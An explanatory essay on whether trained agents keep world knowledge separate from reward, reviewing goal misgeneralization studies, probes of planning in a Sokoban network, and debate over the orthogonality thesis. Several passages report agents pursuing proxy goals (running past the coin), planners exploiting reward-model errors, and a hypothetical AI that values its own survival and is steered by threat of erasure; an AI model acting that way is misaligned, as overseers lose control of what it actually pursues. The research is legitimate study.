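The proof includes a procedure for computing the estimate. Suppose a sticky lever moves on 70% of pulls and springs back each time. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

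- press the green button, then pull the lever ten times and have it move at most $k$ times
- press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and have it move more than $k$ times.

The experimenter raises $k$ until the agent presses green, and needs to see only which button it presses. In 10 pulls, the lever has a 35% chance of moving at most six times and a 62% chance of moving at most seven times, so a perfect agent switches to green at $k=7$. The experimenter then subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of pulls, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pulls, the agent switches at $k=70$ and the estimate is 0.695.

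A goal with ten pulls has depth 21, and one with 100 pulls has depth 201. For an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Rare transitions are harder to recover. At depth 201, the bound for a transition with probability 0.01 is slightly more than 0.01, so the agent may not have learned that the transition can happen.

Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals concern only the next moment, its optimal policy places no limits on any transition probability. For example, suppose the green button turns on a light with probability 0.9 and the red button with probability 0.8. The agent only has to know that green is better for getting the light on and red for keeping it off. It would make the same choices if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Policies for goals with many steps reveal more about the probabilities because the agent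 has to compare a probability with a series of thresholds.

The theorem also does not apply to a Q-network trained on a single reward, because such a network has no input for a goal and the experimenter cannot put the questions to it. The theorem does show that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of long goals must have learned the world's dynamics, whatever its design. In terms of the three tests, a broadly replaceable reward requires the information in a world model, but the agent need not keep that information in a separate part. Richens and colleagues say the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

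Their experiment tested only model-based agents, so it doesn't fill this gap. Each agent learned a model of a random world with 20 situations and five actions, and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. With goals of depth up to 100, its average error was 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents, but the experiment doesn't show how often model-free training produces an agent competent enough for the procedure to be useful.

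### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, which excludes many trained policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to random choices if $\delta$ is below 1/2. The limit matters because an agent that tossed a coin to pick a button and then pursued its half of the goal perfectly would always reach at least half the best possible success rate, but an observer could learn nothing about the lever from its choice of button.

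*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random choices and requires the agent to do well only on average over the test goals, which is much closer to what developers can measure. But this weaker assumption adds a term to the bound on the average error. The term is slightly larger than the agent's average failure rate, and longer goals do not remove it.

When part of the world is hidden, an agent's either-or choices may not reveal the probabilities it acts on. Suppose an agent can bet on whether a light behind a door is on. The best bet is the same whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.8. Nayebi proves that even an agent that always bets correctly can leave such probabilities undetermined. Nayebi's remedy is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the light and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an agent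 that acts on a probability of 0.8 prefers the light to eight of them, while one that acts on 0.6 prefers it to six. For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. An average failure rate of 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

An agent also needs memory when part of its situation is hidden. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent whose memory is the same after both must do badly after at least one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what an agent must remember when it has to infer the structure of the world from its own experience.

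Nayebi stresses that an agent needs to represent only the distinctions its goals test. As with value equivalence, an agent in the two-feature world could succeed at every goal about A without learning anything about B.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of a trained network, that of a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, where a badly placed box can make a level unsolvable. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board and updates them three times before each move. The agent trained on 250 million steps of play.

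Bush and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve Sokoban on its own. The probes did far better with the network's internal numbers than with the raw board, so the network must already have computed much of what they predicted.

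A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. They edited the network's internal numbers so that the short route appeared to be one the agent would never take and the long route appeared to be the plan. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when the edits came from trained probes and, as a control, from random ones.

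| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random probes varied widely in their results, but the trained probes did much better in every layer, so the plans affect what the agent does.

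The decoded plans also developed the way a search does. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network dropped some that could not work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, its plans improved during the extra updates. When they placed a new wall across a planned route, the network found another route.

This is strong evidence that a network trained only for reward can learn to predict the consequences of its actions. The evidence that these predictions are separate from the reward is much weaker. The probes decode what will happen given what this agent is going to do, so the predictions already depend on its policy. The plans also serve the training goal. They still connected boxes to targets when the researchers removed the agent from the board, and the researchers' edits changed a box's route but not its destination. A test of separation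 would have to make the network plan for a different outcome, such as leaving every box in a corner.

Sokoban also suits this network, whose internal grid matches the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a small version of Pacman, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### One behaviour, many goals

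Recovering an agent's objective runs into a problem that more observation cannot solve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, treat a policy as the product of a planner and a reward. They show that many different pairs produce exactly the same policy. In the lever world, two of them are:

| Planner | Reward for the lever | Reward for going right | Behaviour |
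|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1 | 0.5 | Goes left and pulls the lever |
| Minimises reward | −1 | −0.5 | Goes left and pulls the lever |

A planner that ignores reward and always goes left would fit just as well, whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd planner-reward pairs are about as simple as any that fit, so choosing the simplest pair does not reliably rule them out.

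The pairs would behave differently if someone replaced the reward. Given a reward for turning on the light, the maximiser would press the switch, the minimiser would avoid it and the third planner would keep pulling the lever. Nobody can run this experiment directly on an ordinary policy network, because it has no place to insert the new reward.

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by also assuming that the experimenter supplies the goals and knows that the agent is good at achieving them. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour, makes a similar assumption when it treats the agent as a near-optimal planner. Even then, determining the reward fully requires the agent's best policy in several environments, just as the extraction procedure requires several goals. Anyone can check an estimate of the dynamics by pulling the lever a hundred times, but no such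 measurement of the outside world can show that the agent is a maximiser.

### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained model-free agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem.

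A network that had learned only to move right and jump when something was in the way could behave as these agents did on the new levels. Such a network would have no stored goal for an engineer to correct. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking the coin and with heading right, and the agents' behaviour on the new levels shows only which of these describes them better. It does not establish that the agents had separate skills and goals, or that only the skills carried over.

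In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later looked for the goal inside a network. Their agent had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of internal numbers, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly redirect the agent to another place by editing these channels.

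This suggests that a small part of a model-free agent's goal can be replaced. The channels record where the cheese is, which is a fact about the maze, and the tendency to approach the cheese lies elsewhere in the network. Editing the channels changes where the agent goes, but would not make it avoid cheese or take the longest route. Mini and colleagues also describe the goal representations as redundant and spread over the network, so there was no single component to swap.

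### Successor features

Some agents keep the reward separate without learning a full world model. They use *successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017 as an extension of an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. The designer, or another learning process, chooses a list of features $\phi$ that describe each step, such as whether the light came on. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r=\phi\cdot w$. For a policy $\pi$, the agent learns how much of each feature to expect in the future:

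$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\phi_{t+k}\Bigr],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

The value is therefore the product of a prediction and a set of reward weights, $w$. The designer can change the reward by changing $w$, and every value updates at once.

The prediction $\psi^\pi$ still combines the world's dynamics with the policy. Suppose the features in the lever world record whether the agent pulled the lever, turned on the light or went right, and there is no discounting. If the agent always pulls the lever in the room under the old policy, the prediction for going left is (1, 0, 0). The new reward has weights (0, 1, 0.5), so the agent values going left at 0 and going right at 0.5. It therefore goes right, as AIQI did after the same change of reward.

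Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing predictions for several policies. For each action, the agent computes the value under every stored policy and uses the highest. If one of the stored policies turns on the light after going left, the value of going left rises to 1 and the agent immediately behaves correctly. If the predictions are accurate, the combined policy does at least as well on the new reward as any stored policy. It can still be worse than the best policy if none of the old ones did anything useful for the new goal.

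Successor features keep prediction and reward in separate components, $\psi$ and $w$. But $\psi$ is not trained separately from reward if the policy it describes was chosen using the old reward. The reward can be replaced as long as the features can express the new one and the stored policies include behaviour that suits it.

### Language models that act

Developers of a language-model agent first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. They then use reinforcement learning to improve its performance on tasks, which changes the same weights. Dreamer 4 is trained in the same order but has a separate policy head, whereas a language model uses one output for both prediction and policy. The probability that a language model gives a word is at first an estimate of how likely that word is to come next in a document, and after reinforcement learning it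 is also part of the agent's policy.

These agents usually receive their task as text, so they can take on a new goal without further training, like the goal-conditioned agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. But the effects of the training reward remain in the weights, whatever goal the user puts in the prompt.

Predicting documents does not directly train a model to predict what its own actions will do. Some developers therefore add a phase that rewards the agent for predicting its next observation, expecting better predictions to lead to better actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) tested this expectation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. The main environment was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out through text.

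They trained three versions of the model on the same prompts. The first earned reward when its prediction resembled the true next observation. The second earned reward when its prediction resembled a mismatched observation, taken from a different moment in the data. The third received a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The table shows the results when the prompt listed the available actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
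|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse than before but tripled its success rate. This gain was 89% as large as the gain from training on true observations. When the prompt did not list the available actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three, solving 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on mismatched observations.

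Much of the improvement seems to have come from better habits. All three trained models compared more possible actions before choosing, and the share of steps spent on repetition fell from 25% to 2–3%. In one example, the model trained on mismatched observations wrote that a microwave would not heat an apple, considered the stove instead, and then used the microwave successfully.

The example suggests a limit of the prediction test, which measures what the model writes when asked for a forecast. Training on mismatched observations may have made those forecasts worse without damaging the knowledge the model uses to act. At 710 fixed decision points, the models trained on true and mismatched observations differed greatly in how strongly they favoured the true next observation, but they chose similar actions after reasoning. Something other than knowledge of the environment also affects the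 test score, since it rose by 7 percentage points under a random reward.

The audit shows that, within one set of weights, the accuracy of stated predictions and success at tasks can move in opposite directions. It doesn't show how task rewards affect a language model's predictions, because no version earned reward for completing a task. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, but every version there solved fewer than 2% of tasks in one attempt, so that comparison is weak evidence.

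Accurate prediction may matter more in other settings. Che and colleagues cite a controlled Rubik's cube study by Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which training a model to predict the cube's true state made that state easier to decode from the model's activations. The more accurately a probe could decode the state, the more the model gained from later reinforcement learning.

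## What follows for the orthogonality thesis

Most trained agents separate prediction from reward less than AIXI's equation does. This could matter for the orthogonality thesis because Armstrong begins his defence of it with AIXI. The thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal.

### The argument from AIXI

Armstrong defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. He also leaves out goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for example by taking it twenty years to check each time what the goal is. The argument from AIXI has four steps:

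1. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, which pays the agent for bringing about what the goal requires.
2. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of a reward signal, up to a finite constant.
3. Computable relatives of AIXI come close to its efficiency. Armstrong names AIXItl and the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change would help.
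4. All these agents work for whatever reward signal they are given.

Armstrong concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems true in the extreme theoretical case. In an earlier draft, he referred to a utility function instead of a reward signal and said that the thesis seems "trivially true" in this case.

AIXI cannot exist in our world, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal tries to design an agent that could exist here and would pursue the same goal. He argues that if the super-agent would succeed, then such an agent is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

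### How well the steps hold

The first step depends on whether the agent or the game measures success. In Pacman, MC-AIXI-CTW cannot compute a reward for eating ghosts from its own observations. If the game gives a reward for each ghost eaten, the agent can learn to get that reward. But its goal is then the reward, and a fault in the game that gave the reward when no ghost had been eaten would satisfy that goal equally well. Armstrong mentions such measurement problems and sets them aside.

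The second step is weaker than it looks, since AIXI with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can follow a mediocre policy forever. This hardly affects the argument, which needs only one suitable prior for each goal.

The third step is the weakest, because the agents that most clearly accept any reward are impossible to build, far too slow or not very capable. AIXI is incomputable, and AIXItl would take far too long to choose each action. Hutter's theorem also does not guarantee how much reward AIXItl collects. MC-AIXI-CTW is practical, but it plays only small games.

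The thought experiment doesn't close this gap. The super-agent would design the most effective agent that could exist for its goal, but that agent might still be mediocre. Armstrong gives a better argument in his list of what an opponent must accept, which includes the claim that there is some goal a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve. That claim seems false for most goals that people can understand, and the argument doesn't rely on AIXI.

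The fourth step could mean that a designer chooses the reward signal before the agent starts to learn, or that the designer changes it afterwards. In the second case, AIXI needs new experience to discover the change.

### Choosing a goal before training or after

The AI researcher Beren Millidge names these two cases in his 2023 essay *Orthogonality is expensive*. Orthogonality in design means that people could build an agent for any goal. Orthogonality at run time means that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Armstrong and Yudkowsky defend orthogonality in design.

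Orthogonality by design does not require keeping prediction separate from reward. An engineer could train one Q-learner from scratch with a reward for pulling the lever and another with a reward for turning on the light. Both would learn to do well, though neither could switch to the other's reward without more training. AIQI, which also has no explicit environment model, can in theory learn to do well on different rewards in a very general class of environments. Evidence that MuZero's model depends on its reward therefore doesn't refute Armstrong's thesis.

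Armstrong does not rely on the split either once he turns to agents that people might build. He writes that the thesis would be trivially true if programmers gave an AI an explicit utility function, because they could replace it with another. But he points out that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans do not work this way, and he drops the assumption for the rest of the paper.

Even when a designer trains a new agent for each reward, an agent may score well without having its reward as its final goal. Armstrong counts something as an agent's goal if the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that test, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had a goal closer to reaching the right-hand end of the level than to collecting coins. To produce an agent with a particular final goal, the designer also needs training conditions that distinguish this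 goal from others that would earn the same reward.

In his draft, Armstrong describes a way to give an agent a replaceable goal by joining two programs. The first is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else. The second measures progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the AI if there is none. The designer can change the goal by changing what the second program measures.

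This makes the goal a separate component, but the second program has to work out which actions will satisfy the first. A Q-learner that has only pulled levers could not do that, however severe the threat. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports this by showing that an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of long goals must have learned how its world works.

### The cost of run-time orthogonality

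Millidge objects that full orthogonality at run time is too inefficient to be the normal case. In a fully factored agent, the world model, the planner and the reward function are separate parts, and an engineer can swap any of them. Such an agent has to plan from scratch at every step. It also has to learn and keep information that is useless for its current goal, in case that information is useful for a later one. Designers avoid the repeated planning by training a policy or value function that stores the results, and they avoid the extra learning by letting the reward determine what the agent learns. Millidge sees a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility, with full factoring at the flexible extreme, and expects different designs to fall at different points along it.

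The first drawback is clear from comparing MC-AIXI-CTW, which searches before every action, with Dreamer's actor, which does not search at all. Evidence about the second is mixed. Jin and colleagues proved that preparing for every reward can require a lot of data, yet DreamerV2 lost little on most Atari games without reward gradients. Learning to reconstruct whole images evidently did not use up capacity that the agent needed for its task. The Craftax experiments suggest that the second drawback also depends on how many goals the agent will serve. Millidge similarly considers specialisation a good trade-off only for agents with one task or a few similar ones.

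An agent trained only on reward may still keep information irrelevant to that reward if its network has spare capacity, so Millidge goes too far when he writes that such an agent ignores this information and cannot recover it.

Several readers objected that the thesis had always been about which agents are possible, so the cost of switching goals is not evidence against it. Millidge agreed that he needed another name for his subject and suggested "well factoredness". Another reader proposed that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data such as text, have a limited form of run-time orthogonality. In this view, they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, including most goals a human might have. The reader guessed that some of this ability survives later reinforcement learning.

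### When the goal is a learned model

Millidge argued earlier that the usual picture of AIXI assumes the goal is a built-in function that can assign a value to any state of the world. He asked how a designer would write such a function for an agent meant to fill the universe with paperclips.

The designer could define the function on what the agent observes. The designer would then have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like, and the agent would lose value whenever it looked away from its paperclips to make more. Defining the function on the agent's internal picture of the world solves the problem of looking away, but the designer would have to know in advance how a future superintelligence represents paperclips, and the function could fail when the representation changed. Millidge concludes that a complex goal has to be a learned reward model, which the agent trains on examples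 of situations and their values.

A reader replied that AIXI has a reward channel, not a built-in utility function. This is true of ordinary AIXI, but its reward forecasts then serve as a learned reward model, and someone outside the agent still has to decide when to send a reward. Millidge's point applies more directly to the utility-based version that Wyeth and Hutter describe, which needs a utility function covering every possible history.

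Dreamer's reward head is a learned reward model. It is a separate part that engineers can replace, but it can still be wrong. Millidge warns that a planner tends to exploit the reward model's errors, because a search for the highest predicted reward also finds the largest overestimates.

Suppose going right in the lever world reliably gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent can also choose among untested plans that all give a reward of 0. The reward model's errors on these plans are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the agent compares 10 of the plans, there is a 6% chance that at least one looks better than going right. If it compares 1,000, the chance is 99.8%. A more thorough search therefore makes the agent more likely to choose a worthless plan, even if it predicts each plan's outcome perfectly.

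Millidge is fairly hopeful about learned reward models. Designers could correct them with new data after deployment, and he expects them to generalise about as well as world models, since both would be the same kind of network. He also suggests that an agent that searched too far beyond its reward model's training data would behave incoherently. Another reader objected that decisions that are optimal for a mistaken utility function are still coherent, so such an agent would competently pursue some bizarre goal. The reader seems right as long as the reward model's errors stay the same across decisions, since the agent would then keep choosing the same kind of worthless plan. If the reward model keeps learning from the results, the agent will abandon these plans as it finds that they are worthless.

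### Agents as tractable as their goals

Yudkowsky defends the thesis without relying on AIXI. He imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They would still eat, do research and plan ahead, because all of this helps them make paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that this reasoning is as tractable for an agent that wants only paperclips as it is for someone who wants the money.

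The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special complication or defect, so it is as tractable as its goal. Some goals are intractable. For example, nobody could work out how to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

Yudkowsky also points to formulas for agents with enormous computing power, in which the designer can choose the utility function freely. Someone who thinks every AI will end up valuing all sapient life must therefore claim that efficient versions of these formulas are possible for that goal but impossible for making paperclips. The trained agents in earlier sections suggest that making an agent efficient often leaves no place for a designer to insert a new goal after training. But they give no reason to think an efficient agent couldn't have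 the goal of making paperclips if the designer chose that goal before training.

However, the people in the paperclip story have a large advantage because they learned about metal, factories and trade while pursuing other goals, before switching to paperclips. The story shows that an agent with broad knowledge can reason well about a new goal, but not that rewarding an agent only for paperclips could produce such an agent.

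A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* objects to the strong form because some goals do not fit into a world model that is too simple. This does limit weak agents, since an agent that represents only the walls of a maze cannot have a goal about ghosts. But it does not affect Armstrong's version, which concerns only highly intelligent agents.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In 2024 she proposed the "obliqueness thesis", which holds that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that don't depend on it. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same ones.

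Taylor's first argument applies directly to AIXI. She argues that intelligence comes in degrees only for agents with limited computing power, so we can learn little about them from an ideal agent whose utility function can be chosen freely. A limited agent may not have a consistent utility function. This is a fair objection to extending the argument from AIXI to every level of intelligence, though Armstrong needs the argument to hold only at the highest levels.

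She also argues that an observer can attribute different beliefs to an agent and adjust its values to compensate, without changing any choice. Suppose one agent thinks the lever works with probability 0.8, and values a working lever at 1 and going right at 0.5. A second agent thinks the probability is 0.4, but cares twice as much as the first about every outcome if the lever works and a third as much if it is broken. For the second agent, going left is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and going right is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. The first agent's expected values are the same, so both go left.

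Behaviour alone does not determine how an agent divides into probabilities and utilities, just as it does not determine Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planner and reward. A designed agent can still have such a division, because an engineer can read which numbers the program stores as probabilities and which as utilities. The two agents would also act differently after a change of goal. If the engineer gave both the first agent's utilities, the first would still go left, while the second would value going left at only 0.4 and go right.

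Taylor's argument from changing concepts is harder to answer. An agent's goal has to be expressed in some set of concepts, and a more intelligent agent tends to replace its concepts with more accurate ones. It must then translate the old goal into the new concepts, and there may be no uniquely correct translation. Trained agents have a modest version of this problem. For example, a reward output trained on MuZero's hidden states could become wrong when further training changes those states. Tamassia and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the meaning of their symbols in advance, which limited the goals the symbols could express.

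*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes this point further. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that strange minds are possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect an AI that reflects on and improves itself to keep a crude goal left over from training. An agent with the goal of making paperclips would have to use computation to translate "paperclip" into each new picture of physics, so it might lose to competitors that simply sought more intelligence. Nobody has measured how much computation this translation takes, and it could be tiny compared with everything else such an agent computes. The argument is also weaker if one agent has already eliminated its competitors, which the essay treats as a serious objection.

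Estimates of how much intelligence and values depend on each other are still guesses. On a scale where 90 degrees means that values are independent of intelligence and 0 means that they fully converge, Taylor's rough guess is 3 degrees, and one of her readers guessed 60. Taylor admits it is unclear what her number measures.

### Goals that are harder to train

Reinforcement learning does not work equally well for every reward. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor gives the example of an agent meant to beat Minecraft. Rewarding it only for beating the game fails in practice. An agent that also earns rewards for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to win, although its reward no longer matches the intended goal. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is a "non-orthogonal architecture" and suspects that almost every other architecture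 is too.

MuZero's failure in Montezuma's Revenge and DreamerV3's use of milestone rewards in Minecraft support the narrower claim about reinforcement learning. The goals in both games are tractable by Yudkowsky's standard, since people can and would achieve them for money. The extra difficulty comes from learning by trial and error with almost no feedback.

Yudkowsky could accept all this, because his thesis concerns the whole space of designs, not one way of training. Taylor allows that some orthogonal architecture may exist, but she thinks we would learn little from it about the agents people build. Designers can also reduce the dependence on a sparse reward by separating learning about the world from learning the goal, as in Dreamer 4 and Keller's agents.

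*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to moving from the claim that any combination of intelligence and goal is possible to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them. Differences in how easily goals can be trained matter only for the second claim, because they would make some goals more common among capable agents without making any goal impossible. Armstrong draws the modest practical lesson from his own thesis that designers cannot rely on high intelligence to produce good goals and have to work carefully to instil them.

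The strong form would face a more serious difficulty if there were a goal that a capable agent could not keep. Yudkowsky reports, though he is unsure he is quoting correctly, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives this possibility significant weight, but not as his leading hypothesis. Perhaps only some tractable goals remain stable when a powerful agent with limited computing power reflects on itself. Goals that are direct functions of sense data might be stable because the agent can check them while it retrains itself, but goals about human welfare might not be. Yudkowsky accepts that such difficulties would contradict his thesis.

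Researchers could test part of the disagreement about training now. They could choose several goals that skilled people find equally easy in the same game, train the same agent design separately on each, and compare how much experience it needs. They could then repeat the experiment with a world model trained beforehand on data gathered without any of the goals. Any differences that disappeared would have come from exploration and learning about the world, while any that remained would be better evidence that some goals are harder to give to a capable agent, at least with that design.
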